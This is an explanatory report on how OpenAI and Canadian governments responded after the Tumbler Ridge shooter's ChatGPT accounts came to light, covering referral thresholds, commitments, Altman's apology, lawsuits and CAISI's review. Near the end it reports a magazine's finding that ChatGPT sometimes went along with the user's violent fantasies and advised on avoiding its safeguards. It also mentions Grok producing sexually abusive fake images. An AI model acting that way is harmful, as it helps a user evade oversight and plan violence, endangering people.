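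Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner doubted that the government was able or willing to deal with AI policy. "I certainly don't see it as a front-burner issue," she told reporters. She urged ministers to be less reactive and repeated her party's offer to cooperate, on the condition that Canadians should not have to give up civil liberties, "particularly on speech", to be safe online, according to Osman. A law requiring companies to pass private conversations to the police could easily meet that objection, which made the offer less useful to Solomon than it first appeared.

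The critics had a recent example in Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, which had produced a wave of sexually abusive fake images earlier in 2026. Osman reported that Britain and the European Union had powers to hold the company accountable, but Canada did not. So only weeks before they called in OpenAI, the ministers had discovered that they had no law for an AI company's conduct.

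Ministers answered that bills were on the way. In late 2025, Fraser had introduced a bill against sharing sexualized deepfakes without consent. Solomon said work was under way to update PIPEDA, but not when he would introduce the bill or what it would contain. Miller's department was preparing another online harms bill, which ministers promised would be more focused than the one that had stalled in 2024. Solomon described all this as part of a "suite of measures" on online harms and other digital issues.

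This reply was accurate but did not answer much of the criticism. Only one of these bills was already before Parliament, and it dealt with fake sexual images, not a company's decision whether to call the police. The other two might have been relevant, but the government had not introduced them or decided whether they would apply to ChatGPT. In the ministers' defence, Solomon had been in his job for only nine months, and the earlier bills had died in Parliament before he was elected, although his party was in power at the time.

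Smith, the blogger, did not believe that the government would impose any serious penalty, and asked whether anyone really expected Solomon to block OpenAI from Canada or "fine them a paltry sum". Taylor Owen, who directs McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, objected to using the threat of regulation to make companies improve their own rules. In Osman (2026), *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, he called this "the wrong approach" and said regulation was needed "to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it". He had already recommended, in a submission to the government's AI task force, that both planned bills should cover AI platforms.

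Owen's objection is strong if the aim is a lasting rule, because a company that changes its policy to avoid a law can change it back once ministers lose interest. But in February the ministers had no law ready, and even a fast bill would take months, while OpenAI could loosen its referral threshold in days. Pressing the company for immediate changes made sense as long as the government kept working on the legislation. On Thursday 26 February, the Heritage Department reconvened its expert panel on online safety, which included Owen. OpenAI's letter reached the ministers the same day.

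## What did OpenAI promise in writing, and what did Solomon find missing?

On 26 February, two days after the Ottawa meeting, Ann O'Leary wrote to Solomon that OpenAI would strengthen its protocol for referring users to the police, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, direct distressed users to local help, and get better at catching banned users who return. She also disclosed that the account OpenAI banned in June 2025 would be referred to the police under its current rules, and that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. Solomon replied the next day that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the commitments. His complaint was largely fair, although OpenAI said it had already made the most important change, to its referral threshold, before the ministers summoned it.

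### A looser test for calling the police

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to help refine its criteria for a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts now also helped its staff assess difficult cases. The company had made the criteria "more flexible" because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence with ChatGPT.

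A user no longer has to tell the chatbot the target, means and timing of a planned attack before OpenAI will call the police. O'Leary did not set out the old criteria, but the change implies that reviewers looked for these details and were reluctant to refer a user without them. If so, they would have found it hard to report someone who wrote about shootings for days without mentioning a school or a date.

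Reviewers can now rely on other signs, but O'Leary did not list them. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) repeated her description of the criteria almost word for word. It added that reviewers consider patterns of behaviour over time and that investigators assess the most serious cases using "structured criteria", which OpenAI did not publish.

O'Leary's description of OpenAI's test kept the word "imminent", requiring an "imminent and credible risk". It is not obvious how a reviewer can tell that violence is imminent if the user never mentions when it will happen. Her one example makes the test harder to understand. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today, but the attack was then eight months away. Reviewers may now use "imminent" loosely, to cover someone who seems dangerous but has no known date in mind. Or hindsight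 may have influenced her answer, since she introduced it with the words "with the benefit of our continued learnings", which could include what the company learned from the shooting itself. The ministers could not check because they had not seen the conversations.

The September lawsuits that Bond reported on allege that executives overruled OpenAI's investigators in June 2025, which the company denies. If they did, the old threshold did not stop the referral, and a looser one would not necessarily prevent a repeat. Who has the final say would matter more than the threshold. O'Leary did not identify who that was, writing only that "OpenAI made a decision" to shut down the account and that "we did not identify" planning that met the threshold.

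### Which promises were new?

The looser criteria and the outside experts were already in place when O'Leary wrote. Her new promise on referrals was to keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government and experts, taking account of Tumbler Ridge and "the Canadian context". This would include further analysis of how OpenAI assesses risk, and "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Transparency could be valuable if OpenAI published how many users it reports, but she did not say what the company would disclose, or to whom.

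Some of the news coverage did not clearly separate OpenAI's new changes from its earlier ones. According to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), police would have learned of the account if the "immediate steps" in the letter had been in place at the time. B.C. premier David Eby said OpenAI had told his government that its changed thresholds would have led to a referral had they been in place before the killings. But if O'Leary's dates are right, they were already in place by then. Writing 16 days after the shooting, she described changes made several months earlier, which was too late for the decision in June 2025 but apparently well before February 2026.

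So for months, OpenAI probably had a looser threshold and still held the records of an account that met it. If reviewers had rechecked the accounts they had banned for violence, they might have found Van Rootselaar's and called the police before the attack. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had tried this, and her four commitments did not include a review of old cases.

The direct police contacts were new, and the ministers had asked for them. Court documents that news organizations later obtained suggest why they might help. On 15 February the FBI told Canadian investigators that OpenAI had found two accounts it believed were the shooter's, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). OpenAI had asked British Columbia for an RCMP contact three days earlier. Information about a killing in Canada should not need to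 pass through an American agency, though the documents are heavily redacted and OpenAI may have spoken to the RCMP directly in those three days.

OpenAI had already planned some of the local help it promised. In August 2025, it wrote that it was tailoring crisis resources to users in the United States and Europe and planned to expand to "other global markets". At the time, ChatGPT sent people expressing suicidal intent to a national helpline in the US or Britain, and to an international directory elsewhere. O'Leary now promised resources specific to a user's country or region when OpenAI knows where the user is. She also wanted ChatGPT to calm users who were in distress or "pursuing prohibited behavior". This might help some people before they become dangerous, but it has little to do with the decision that led to the summons.

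### The second account

OpenAI has a system for spotting people who open a new account after a ban, including a ban for violent activity, but O'Leary admitted that it had missed Van Rootselaar. The company found the shooter's second account only after her name became public, and O'Leary wrote that it shared the account with police "upon its discovery". The court documents are consistent with this. Police named the shooter on 11 February, and the RCMP knew of both accounts by the 15th, nine days before the Ottawa meeting. CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026) also gives the date as the 15th. The public learned of the second account from the letter.

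O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account, how long she used it, what she wrote or whether OpenAI's software had flagged any of it. Without these facts, it is hard to judge how much the looser referral threshold would have helped. If the software never flagged the account, no reviewer would have had a chance to apply the threshold to it.

O'Leary promised, in the last sentence of her fourth commitment, that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. These thresholds determine which conversations a person at OpenAI ever looks at, and they are separate from the referral threshold. The ministers had concentrated on what the company's reviewers did with a flagged account, and this promise got little attention.

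In April, the public still did not know what the second account contained, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). The RCMP had obtained a court order on 6 March that gave OpenAI 14 days to hand over records from both accounts, CFJC Today reported. The officer who applied for the order wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, OpenAI was not under investigation.

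O'Leary promised to "better prevent attempts to evade our safeguards", but the families who sued in April deny that Van Rootselaar had to evade anything. According to Futurism, they allege that OpenAI's customer service tells users with deactivated accounts that they can open another with the same email address after 30 days. In a statement quoted in Tumbler RidgeLines' *Families of shooting victims file suit*, their lawyers add that OpenAI told users in a public document that they could open one immediately with a different address.

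If that is true of users banned for violence, OpenAI was inviting back the same people its detection system was supposed to catch. Better software would then help little unless the company also changed its instructions. The instructions may have been meant for other customers, such as people who had closed their own accounts. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mother Jones that the company had a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist violence but declined to comment on specific allegations. The claim about the instructions should be easier to settle than the one about who overruled whom in June 2025, because the emails and the public document can be checked for the advice.

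### Solomon's answer on 27 February

On Thursday Solomon's press secretary, Sofia Ouslis, told Osman that ministers were still reviewing the letter. In a statement the next day, Solomon noted OpenAI's "willingness" to strengthen its referral protocol, set up police contacts and improve its safeguards, but said he had not seen how the company would put these commitments into practice. A Canadian Press story published by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, quotes much of the statement.

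Solomon wanted to know how OpenAI's human reviewers make decisions, apply the thresholds for escalating a case, and balance privacy against public safety. He also asked whether those decisions took proper account of "Canadian context and best practices", according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He said decisions affecting Canadians "must reflect Canadian laws, Canadian standards, and Canadian expertise".

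O'Leary had touched on all of this but answered little of it. She mentioned experts but did not say whether any were Canadian or knew how Canadian police handle a person who may be dangerous. She wrote that OpenAI tries to protect users' privacy while "taking action when needed for public safety", but did not explain how the company resolves conflicts between the two. A more flexible threshold will almost certainly send more harmless people's conversations to the police, and she did not indicate how many.

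Solomon's own demands were also still vague. He asked OpenAI to follow Canadian standards for calling the police, but the government had not written those standards. In the parts of the statement that reporters quoted, he did not say what a detailed plan should contain or set a deadline for one.

Solomon said he would take the matter to Sam Altman the following week, to make sure the company turned its commitments into "concrete action". As chief executive, Altman could assign staff and set deadlines, which a vice-president of policy might not be able to do. Altman had not yet commented publicly on the shooting as of 4 March, the day of their call, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to meet AI minister, B.C. premier over safety changes* (2026).

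Solomon also planned to meet other AI companies operating in Canada. He wanted a "consistent and clear approach to escalation, local coordination, and youth protection" (Osman, 2026, *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols*). Including them made sense because someone OpenAI bans can sign up with a competitor the same day. O'Leary had offered to help the government bring the industry together to develop "best practices" for referrals, including for young users, but these would have been voluntary.

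### How much of a plan was in the letter?

A detailed plan would normally name who is responsible for each step, set a deadline for it, include a way to measure success, and give someone outside the company a role in checking the results. The table shows whether each commitment in O'Leary's letter meets these criteria.

| Commitment | Owner | Date | Measurable standard | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
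| Stronger referral protocol | None named | None | Partial: the June 2025 account would now qualify, but the criteria are unpublished | Partial: work with the Canadian government and experts, and unspecified "transparency" |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | None named | None | Partial: the contacts will either exist or not, but there is no time limit for passing on a case | None promised, though police would know if they had a contact |
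| Local crisis resources | None named | None | Partial: help must be specific to the user's country or region | None promised, though any user could test it |
| Better detection of banned users who return | None named | None; "periodically" for reviews of the automated thresholds | None | None |

Solomon's complaint applies to every row. O'Leary called the steps "immediate" but gave no date for any of them, and she named no one responsible beyond writing "OpenAI will."

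Some of the commitments are easier to check than others. Outsiders could find out whether OpenAI had delivered the police contacts and local helplines, but these two have the least to do with why the police heard nothing in June 2025. It would be much harder to tell whether OpenAI was making better decisions about whom to report, or catching more of the banned users who returned. The company could have promised to regularly test its system for detecting returning users and publish the share it caught.

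CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, also raised the lack of an outside check, pointing out that companies face no "public accountability or enforceable consequences" when they misjudge whether to report a user. OpenAI's offer to work with the government on its criteria, the partial exception in the table, would have given officials some influence over the rules, but it would not have let them see how the company applied those rules to a particular account.

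### Why Eby called it "cold comfort"

Eby's objection went further than Solomon's. On Thursday he called OpenAI's changes "cold comfort" for the people of Tumbler Ridge, who he said would live with the consequences of its decision for the rest of their lives. He told reporters the case showed that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when nothing happens to them for failing to meet them, Osman reported. A detailed plan would not have met his objection, because OpenAI would still have chosen its own threshold.

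He was a little kinder on Friday, saying that OpenAI "did come forward" after the attack and had not tried to cover anything up. But the most generous description he could offer of its earlier silence was "a colossal, horrific mistake." He wanted Altman to support a national threshold at which every AI company would have to report, with clear penalties for those that did not. CKOM also reported that he promised a public process, perhaps a coroner's inquest or a public inquiry, once the police had finished investigating.

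Eby said the national rule should cover people who are "planning violence" and using AI tools to develop their plans. Unlike OpenAI's test in June 2025, his rule would not require the violence to be imminent, but a company could still have argued that violent scenarios were not a plan. The criteria O'Leary described do not require a user to discuss the details of an attack, so in that respect they may cover more cases than the law Eby was asking for.

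### What could OpenAI have written in two days?

Two days is very little time to plan changes to how a company with hundreds of millions of users deals with the police. Some of the work also depended on other people. Canadian police had to decide who would take OpenAI's calls. OpenAI had also offered to develop its referral criteria with the Canadian government, and that offer would have meant little if the criteria were already finished. O'Leary described the commitments as "only the first step".

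OpenAI also had legitimate reasons to hold some things back. Explaining precisely how it detects banned users would help them avoid detection, and the RCMP was still investigating the shooting. The company could also expect lawsuits, the first of which came in March. It took some candour for OpenAI to write that it would now report the account it had kept quiet about, because that admission would be very useful to the families' lawyers.

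But time does not excuse all the gaps, because OpenAI already had much of the missing information. It knew when it had loosened its threshold, who made the final decision on referrals, and how many users it had reported before and after the change. O'Leary could have included these facts without designing anything new or discussing the shooter's conversations. Solomon would have learned more from them about how the company worked than from another promise to improve. OpenAI's April post described the stages of a review, from automated detection through trained staff to a more detailed investigation of the most serious cases, but it gave no figures for referrals and did not say who makes the final decision.

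## What did Sam Altman agree to on 4 March?

According to Solomon, Altman agreed to give the RCMP a direct contact at OpenAI, send distressed users to local support, and re-examine cases the company had already flagged. Altman also agreed to assess how Canadian experts could help review high-risk cases, and to provide a full report on how OpenAI detects dangerous users and banned users who return. Much of this was already in O'Leary's letter of 26 February. The review of old cases was new, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm it when a reporter asked. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, also wanted an apology, which Altman agreed to the next day and made seven weeks later.

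### The video call

Solomon and Altman spoke by video for half an hour that Wednesday afternoon, according to CBC's *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Solomon described the conversation on CBC's *Power & Politics* soon afterwards and then issued a written statement. Altman made no public comment, so the list of what he agreed to comes from Solomon.

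Solomon said on television that Altman had expressed "horror and responsibility in general for not flagging". This was the minister's summary, and it does not make clear whether Altman thought OpenAI had made the wrong decision in June 2025 or only regretted what followed.

In the written statement, Solomon said he had asked for "several actions" and Altman had agreed to them. Solomon also said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body within his department, to examine OpenAI's model. Trent Ernst, who publishes the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines, quoted the statement at length in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*.

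Solomon's two accounts differ on the Canadian experts. On television he said Altman had agreed to include them in OpenAI's safety office, where staff assess threats and decide whether to tell the police. In his written statement, OpenAI had committed only to "assess how they would include" them. The written version is safer to rely on, and it would allow the company to study the idea and then reject it.

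### How much of the list was new?

The table compares Solomon's list with the letter O'Leary had sent six days earlier.

| Solomon's list, 4 March | O'Leary's letter, 26 February | New on 4 March? |
|---|---|---|
| A direct point of contact with the RCMP | Direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement | No, except that it names the RCMP |
| Local support services for people in distress | Local helplines and other resources when OpenAI knows the user's location | No |
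| A review of previously flagged cases, with missed ones going to the RCMP | Not mentioned | Yes |
| An assessment of how to include Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in identifying and reviewing high-risk cases | Work with the Canadian government and experts on the referral criteria | Partly: the experts might help with individual cases as well as the criteria |
| A full report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators | Better systems for detecting them | Partly: the report is new, but the work on the systems is not |

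Altman's commitments appeared to "closely mirror" the letter, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. That is true of the police contact and the local support. But the police commitment may have become narrower, since the RCMP is not the local force in cities such as Toronto and Montreal and would have to pass on a warning about someone there.

The report was a modest gain because it would give the government something to examine. But Solomon did not say in his published remarks when the report would be delivered or whether the public would see it.

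Solomon's list leaves out two of O'Leary's earlier promises, "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" and regular checks of the thresholds at which OpenAI's software flags possible violence. Both promises still stood, but Solomon could have used the call to establish what the first one meant.

Solomon also got no public answer to his main question, how OpenAI's reviewers apply their thresholds. After the call, he still wanted to know what the new protocols were and how they determine that a threat is imminent, according to *Solomon tells OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that Tumbler Ridge deserves apology* (Depner, 2026). Half an hour was short for such a complicated subject, but Altman could have had his staff send the criteria to the minister in confidence.

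### Why did Solomon want old cases reviewed?

OpenAI's staff apply the referral threshold when they review an account, so if the company later loosens it, the change affects only accounts reviewed from then on. The police still won't know about someone whose account staff closed the month before, even if the case would easily meet the new threshold.

Van Rootselaar's first account was one such case, because OpenAI says it would meet the current criteria. There could have been other users like her.

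Solomon asked Altman to apply "what they say is their new safety standards" to cases the company had already flagged, so that OpenAI could find any it would now refer and report them promptly to the RCMP. Solomon said Altman had confirmed the company was doing this.

It is less clear how many cases the review would cover. Solomon wanted OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). That period would include June 2025. But the written statement mentions only "previously flagged cases", which could mean everything the software had flagged or just the accounts sent for human review. Solomon presumably meant Canadian users, since the results would go to the RCMP.

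A review like this can find only what the software flagged at the time, so it might have missed Van Rootselaar's second account.

Old conversations are also harder to act on. A user who wrote about an attack ten months ago may have got help since, and OpenAI may have seen nothing more from them after the ban. Under the suspected-offence exception in PIPEDA, the privacy law, it would be difficult to argue from last year's messages alone that a crime is about to happen, although some messages might themselves be evidence of an offence.

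Even so, this was the most useful item on Solomon's list, because it was the only one that could have brought Van Rootselaar's first account to police attention after June 2025, if OpenAI had done it when it loosened the threshold. Its main weakness was that OpenAI would check its own past decisions, and nobody outside the company would review the cases it chose not to report.

### What did OpenAI confirm?

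OpenAI confirmed the call. A spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman and Solomon had discussed the steps the company was taking, including stronger referral criteria and systems that better "account for country and community context". Both measures were already in the letter. The spokesperson did not specifically confirm that OpenAI would apply its new standards to old cases.

Other reporters learned less. Ernst received one sentence about OpenAI's commitment to keep working with the Canadian government, and the company did not answer several requests from CBC.

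None of this amounts to a denial, and OpenAI could have corrected Solomon's public announcement of the agreement if he had got it wrong. The company may have been wary of saying that it was searching for other dangerous users it had failed to report, especially with lawsuits likely. But if the review was already under way, as Solomon said, OpenAI could easily have confirmed it. Without confirmation, the public had only the minister's word for the most important new commitment.

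### Eby's call with Altman

Eby had asked for an apology before either politician spoke to Altman. Solomon told Altman on 4 March that the people of Tumbler Ridge deserved one and that he "absolutely" supported the premier's request, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). When CBC asked whether Altman would apologize, Solomon replied that Altman "will tell the premier what he's going to tell him".

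Eby spoke to Altman the next afternoon, Thursday 5 March. O'Leary, Tumbler Ridge mayor Darryl Krakowka and members of the premier's staff joined the call. Eby called the conversation "tough", according to CTV News' *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge, says B.C. premier*. CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that Eby said Krakowka had been "characteristically blunt" and had described talking every morning to families who wake up and find their children gone.

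Eby said in Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge* that he had asked for an apology to the community and for OpenAI to join him in calling for a federal law that would make every AI company report threats above a minimum threshold.

Eby said afterwards that Altman was "prepared to apologize". Everyone on the call had accepted that an apology was "nowhere near sufficient" but also "completely necessary". Krakowka would work with OpenAI on its public statements so that they did not retraumatize the town. Eby would not describe Altman's feelings because he had promised Altman not to speak for him, though Solomon had described them on television the day before.

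Altman agreed to a slightly weaker version of Eby's second request. He said OpenAI would help the province develop recommendations to Ottawa for a standard that would be effective and "could actually be implemented". This let the company help design the rule and gave it a basis for arguing that a particular version was unworkable.

OpenAI confirmed both commitments to CTV News that evening and said Altman would work with Eby and Krakowka to "find the best way to convey his apology". The day before, it had been much less specific about Solomon's list.

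Eby said Altman had been under no obligation to take the call. He also said a review by his staff suggested OpenAI had better reporting standards than similar companies in Canada, but he thought those standards were inadequate because they left OpenAI free to stay silent again.

Eby also disagreed with part of Solomon's approach, although he did not mention the minister. Solomon wanted Canadian experts to help OpenAI assess high-risk cases. Eby said it should not be up to companies "to create a panel of experts that deliberates it internally". He wanted companies to hand over the information and let the police decide what to do with it.

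### The apology

Altman apologized in a letter to the community dated 23 April, ten weeks after the shooting. Eby shared it on social media the next day, according to paNOW's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman 'deeply sorry' over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Krakowka was supposed to be helping OpenAI with its public statements, but he had said at a press conference with Eby that week that he did not know when the apology would come.

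*OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*, in Tumbler RidgeLines, has the full text of Altman's apology. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account", Altman wrote of the account OpenAI had banned in June. He said words could never be enough, but an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" the community had suffered. He said the apology was delayed because he, Eby and Krakowka had agreed the town needed time to grieve.

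Altman explicitly apologized only for OpenAI's failure to call the police. He did not explain why OpenAI had decided against it or say who made the decision, and he did not mention the second account. He repeated his promise to the mayor and the premier to look for ways to prevent similar tragedies, and said OpenAI would keep working with "all levels of government". He did not mention the review of old cases, anything else on Solomon's list, or the reporting standard he had discussed with Eby.

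### How did people in Tumbler Ridge respond?

In a press release, the District of Tumbler Ridge said Altman's letter "may evoke a range of emotions" and encouraged people to take the time and space they needed. It declined to comment on the letter's contents. Krakowka said only that the town was focused on its people and on keeping "care, respect, and accountability" at the forefront.

Cia Edmonds rejected the apology. Her 12-year-old daughter, Maya Gebala, survived being shot in the head but has severe brain injuries. In a statement quoted in Energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026), Edmonds called the letter "empty, soulless" and asked Altman whether he had used ChatGPT to write it. She said that by not telling the police, OpenAI had played "a game of chance with our community" in which only the community could lose.

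Edmonds' lawyers released her statement on 29 April as they announced seven lawsuits in California, including one on Maya's behalf. The plaintiffs complain that OpenAI promises to do better after every tragedy but never promises to stop ChatGPT from discussing violence and self-harm with users. Nothing on Solomon's list would have required OpenAI to stop those conversations. The list dealt mostly with what OpenAI's staff do after the software flags a user, and barely addressed what ChatGPT says to the user before then.

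Other people worried that OpenAI was getting too much attention. Larry Neufeld, who represents Tumbler Ridge in the provincial legislature, agreed after Eby's call in March that AI needed examining. But he blamed the "complete and utter failure" of the province's mental health system and thought the focus was moving away from it, CJME reported. When Eby posted Altman's letter in April, many people who replied online also said OpenAI was only one factor, according to Daily Hive's *B.C. premier calls OpenAI CEO's Tumbler Ridge apology 'grossly insufficient'* (2026).

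Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families", and his relations with the company got much worse. In July the province hired lawyers in British Columbia and California to pursue OpenAI, partly to secure money for rebuilding, including a new school (Government of British Columbia, 2026). In early September Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation and called on Altman "to be good to his word" (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away*, 2026). OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that week that the company would "continue to engage in good faith".

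Later that month the province sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court in California (The News International, *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting*, 2026). On 25 September, after Mother Jones published details of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, Eby said that if the magazine's allegations were true, "they need to be criminally charged" (Joveski, *B.C. officials "shocked" and "angry" after report details Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

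## Were the promises kept, and what had the ministers not been told?

By early December 2026, Altman's apology was the only promise OpenAI had clearly kept. The company had also published one overall figure for its referrals to police, but neither it nor the government had shown publicly that OpenAI had kept its other promises. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which Solomon asked to examine the company, had access to OpenAI's "protocols" by April, but no report from the institute appears to be public. In September, Mother Jones described the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and Solomon's office said he had not known the specifics. British Columbia sued OpenAI the same week, making the unproven allegation that the company's leaders had rejected their staff's advice to call the police.

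### What became of each promise

In the table, "not publicly shown" means there is no clear public evidence either way. OpenAI may have done some of this work without announcing it, particularly where it involves the police.

| Promise | Status in early December 2026 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apology to Tumbler Ridge | Done | Altman's letter of 23 April |
| Direct contact for Canadian police | Not publicly shown | Agreed in February and March, with no clear confirmation that it is working |
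| Review of old flagged cases | Not publicly shown | Solomon said in March that it was under way; there is no public count of cases sent to the RCMP |
| Study of how Canadian experts could help with high-risk cases | Not publicly shown | OpenAI says it uses outside experts, but not whether any are Canadian |
| Report on finding high-risk users and repeat violators | Not publicly shown | OpenAI says its detection has improved; the report is not public |
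| Local help for users in distress | Not publicly shown | No published test or figures |
| Transparency about referrals to police | Partly done | One total for July to September 2026, with no figure for Canada |
| CAISI's examination of OpenAI (Solomon's task) | Partly done | Access by 10 April, but no public report |
| Meetings with other AI companies (Solomon's task) | Partly done | He met Anthropic on 14 April; it is unclear whether he has questioned Google and Meta in the same way |

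The police contact may well exist. Setting it up would take little more than exchanging names and phone numbers, and neither OpenAI nor the RCMP has much reason to advertise it. It is supposed to replace the route through the FBI, from which Canadian investigators had received information about Van Rootselaar's accounts. A Brazilian case suggests that OpenAI still used this route for some foreign cases months later. OpenAI passed information about a user in Brazil to the FBI, which forwarded it to the country's justice ministry, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Brazilian authorities detained the man, who denies guilt, in about the third week of June. OpenAI broke no promise by going through the FBI in this case, because it had promised a direct line to Canada and not to Brazil.

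The missing figures for the review of old cases are harder to excuse, because Solomon could publish them without identifying anyone. They would show how many accounts OpenAI re-examined and how many it sent to the RCMP. Even zero referrals would be worth knowing about, since it could mean that Van Rootselaar's first account was unusual, or that OpenAI's reviewers were still applying the new criteria as narrowly as the old ones.

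Solomon wanted Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing to help with "high-risk cases involving Canadian users", according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. O'Leary had already told him that OpenAI consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, so the main addition was privacy experts. Rijo reports that in October the company said it still relied on mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases, which is close to what O'Leary had written eight months earlier.

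OpenAI says it has improved its detection of people who repeatedly break its rules (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). The report Altman promised was supposed to explain these systems to the government. Without that report, or a published figure for the share of returning users OpenAI catches, the improvement it claims is hard to assess.

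### What do 200 referrals show?

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. As Rijo points out, the company did not say which countries' police received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter.

The lack of a comparison is probably the most serious gap for Ottawa. A sharp rise in referrals after OpenAI loosened its threshold would be good evidence that the new criteria had changed what its reviewers do, but a total for one quarter can't show whether referrals rose.

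Two hundred referrals in three months is a little over two a day for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so Canada's share may be only a few cases a month. If the RCMP has received only a handful of referrals since March, OpenAI could easily compile a Canadian figure.

OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian arrest and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases are weak evidence for a claim about more than 200 referrals, and the accused man's guilt in the Brazilian case is still disputed.

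The company also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. This could do more than anything so far to fulfil O'Leary's promise of "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". OpenAI says the report will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to counts by country. Rijo notes that OpenAI promised to share "meaningful findings", which lets the company decide what is meaningful.

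The first edition will also cover only July to December 2026, but Solomon said in March that OpenAI was already reviewing its old cases. If that review finished before July, the report may not include its results.

OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT itself on the same day. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the chatbot will be able to end a conversation when a user appears to be fixating on violence, and that the company may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations. The families who sued in April complained that OpenAI never promises to stop ChatGPT discussing violence with users, and these changes partly address that complaint. But a pause has the same weakness as the June 2025 ban, because a determined user can open another account unless OpenAI has become better at detecting this.

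### What did CAISI examine?

The federal government set up CAISI in late 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI. It is a research body, not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to share its files or fine one that refuses. Its research wing works on making AI more trustworthy, according to The Logic's *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*.

After the call with Altman in March, the government said Solomon would ask CAISI to examine OpenAI's model and give his office expert technical advice. On 10 April, during a panel at the Liberal Party's convention in Montreal, Solomon said CAISI now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

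CAISI's researchers could examine the model by giving ChatGPT violent requests and recording how it responded, including whether it gave way when a user persisted. They would presumably learn from the protocols what OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to do once the software has flagged someone, which would help answer the question Solomon had been asking since February about how the company decides to call the police. But to see how staff had applied those rules to a difficult account, the researchers would need records of past decisions, and Solomon did not say that CAISI had any.

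He also had limited grounds for saying "all". CAISI cannot compel OpenAI to disclose anything, so it sees only what the company agrees to show it and may not be able to tell whether something is missing. OpenAI could also have asked for confidentiality in return. Still, this access was more than the ministers seem to have got in February. If Solomon was right, government experts could now read the criteria that O'Leary had described in only a few sentences.

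Almost eight months later, it is unclear whether CAISI finished its report. It may have advised Solomon privately, which would fit the original request. But he had promised accountability, and if the findings aren't published, Canadians can't judge what the institute found or whether OpenAI acted on it.

### What Mother Jones reported

On 24 September Mother Jones published the first public account of what was in the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts. Mark Follman, the magazine's national affairs editor, told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the history and spoken to several people with knowledge of it. He found that it included long fantasies about mass killing and discussions of weapons, and that ChatGPT sometimes refused to take part but at other times went along and even advised the user on avoiding its safeguards.

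Follman said the contents were "far more extensive and disturbing" than the public had known. He had seen portions of the history, perhaps not all of it, and had to choose what to publish. OpenAI could have supplied context or disputed his reading, but he said it declined to answer any of his questions over several months.

Solomon's office responded the next day that he had not previously known about the specific conversations, and that the report raised serious questions about how OpenAI had handled warning signs, according to Karadeglija.

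Solomon was partly responsible for what OpenAI had not told him. He had chosen in February not to ask for the details, so he spent seven months pressing the company over its handling of conversations he knew very little about.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on 21 September that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the records. "We should all be asking them why," she told reporters (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). One likely reason is that the province had been preparing since July to sue the company, and few defendants volunteer evidence to the other side before a court makes them, though that doesn't fully justify the refusal. Three days after Sharma spoke, a magazine published extracts from the records that OpenAI had refused to give the province.

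### What had OpenAI left out?

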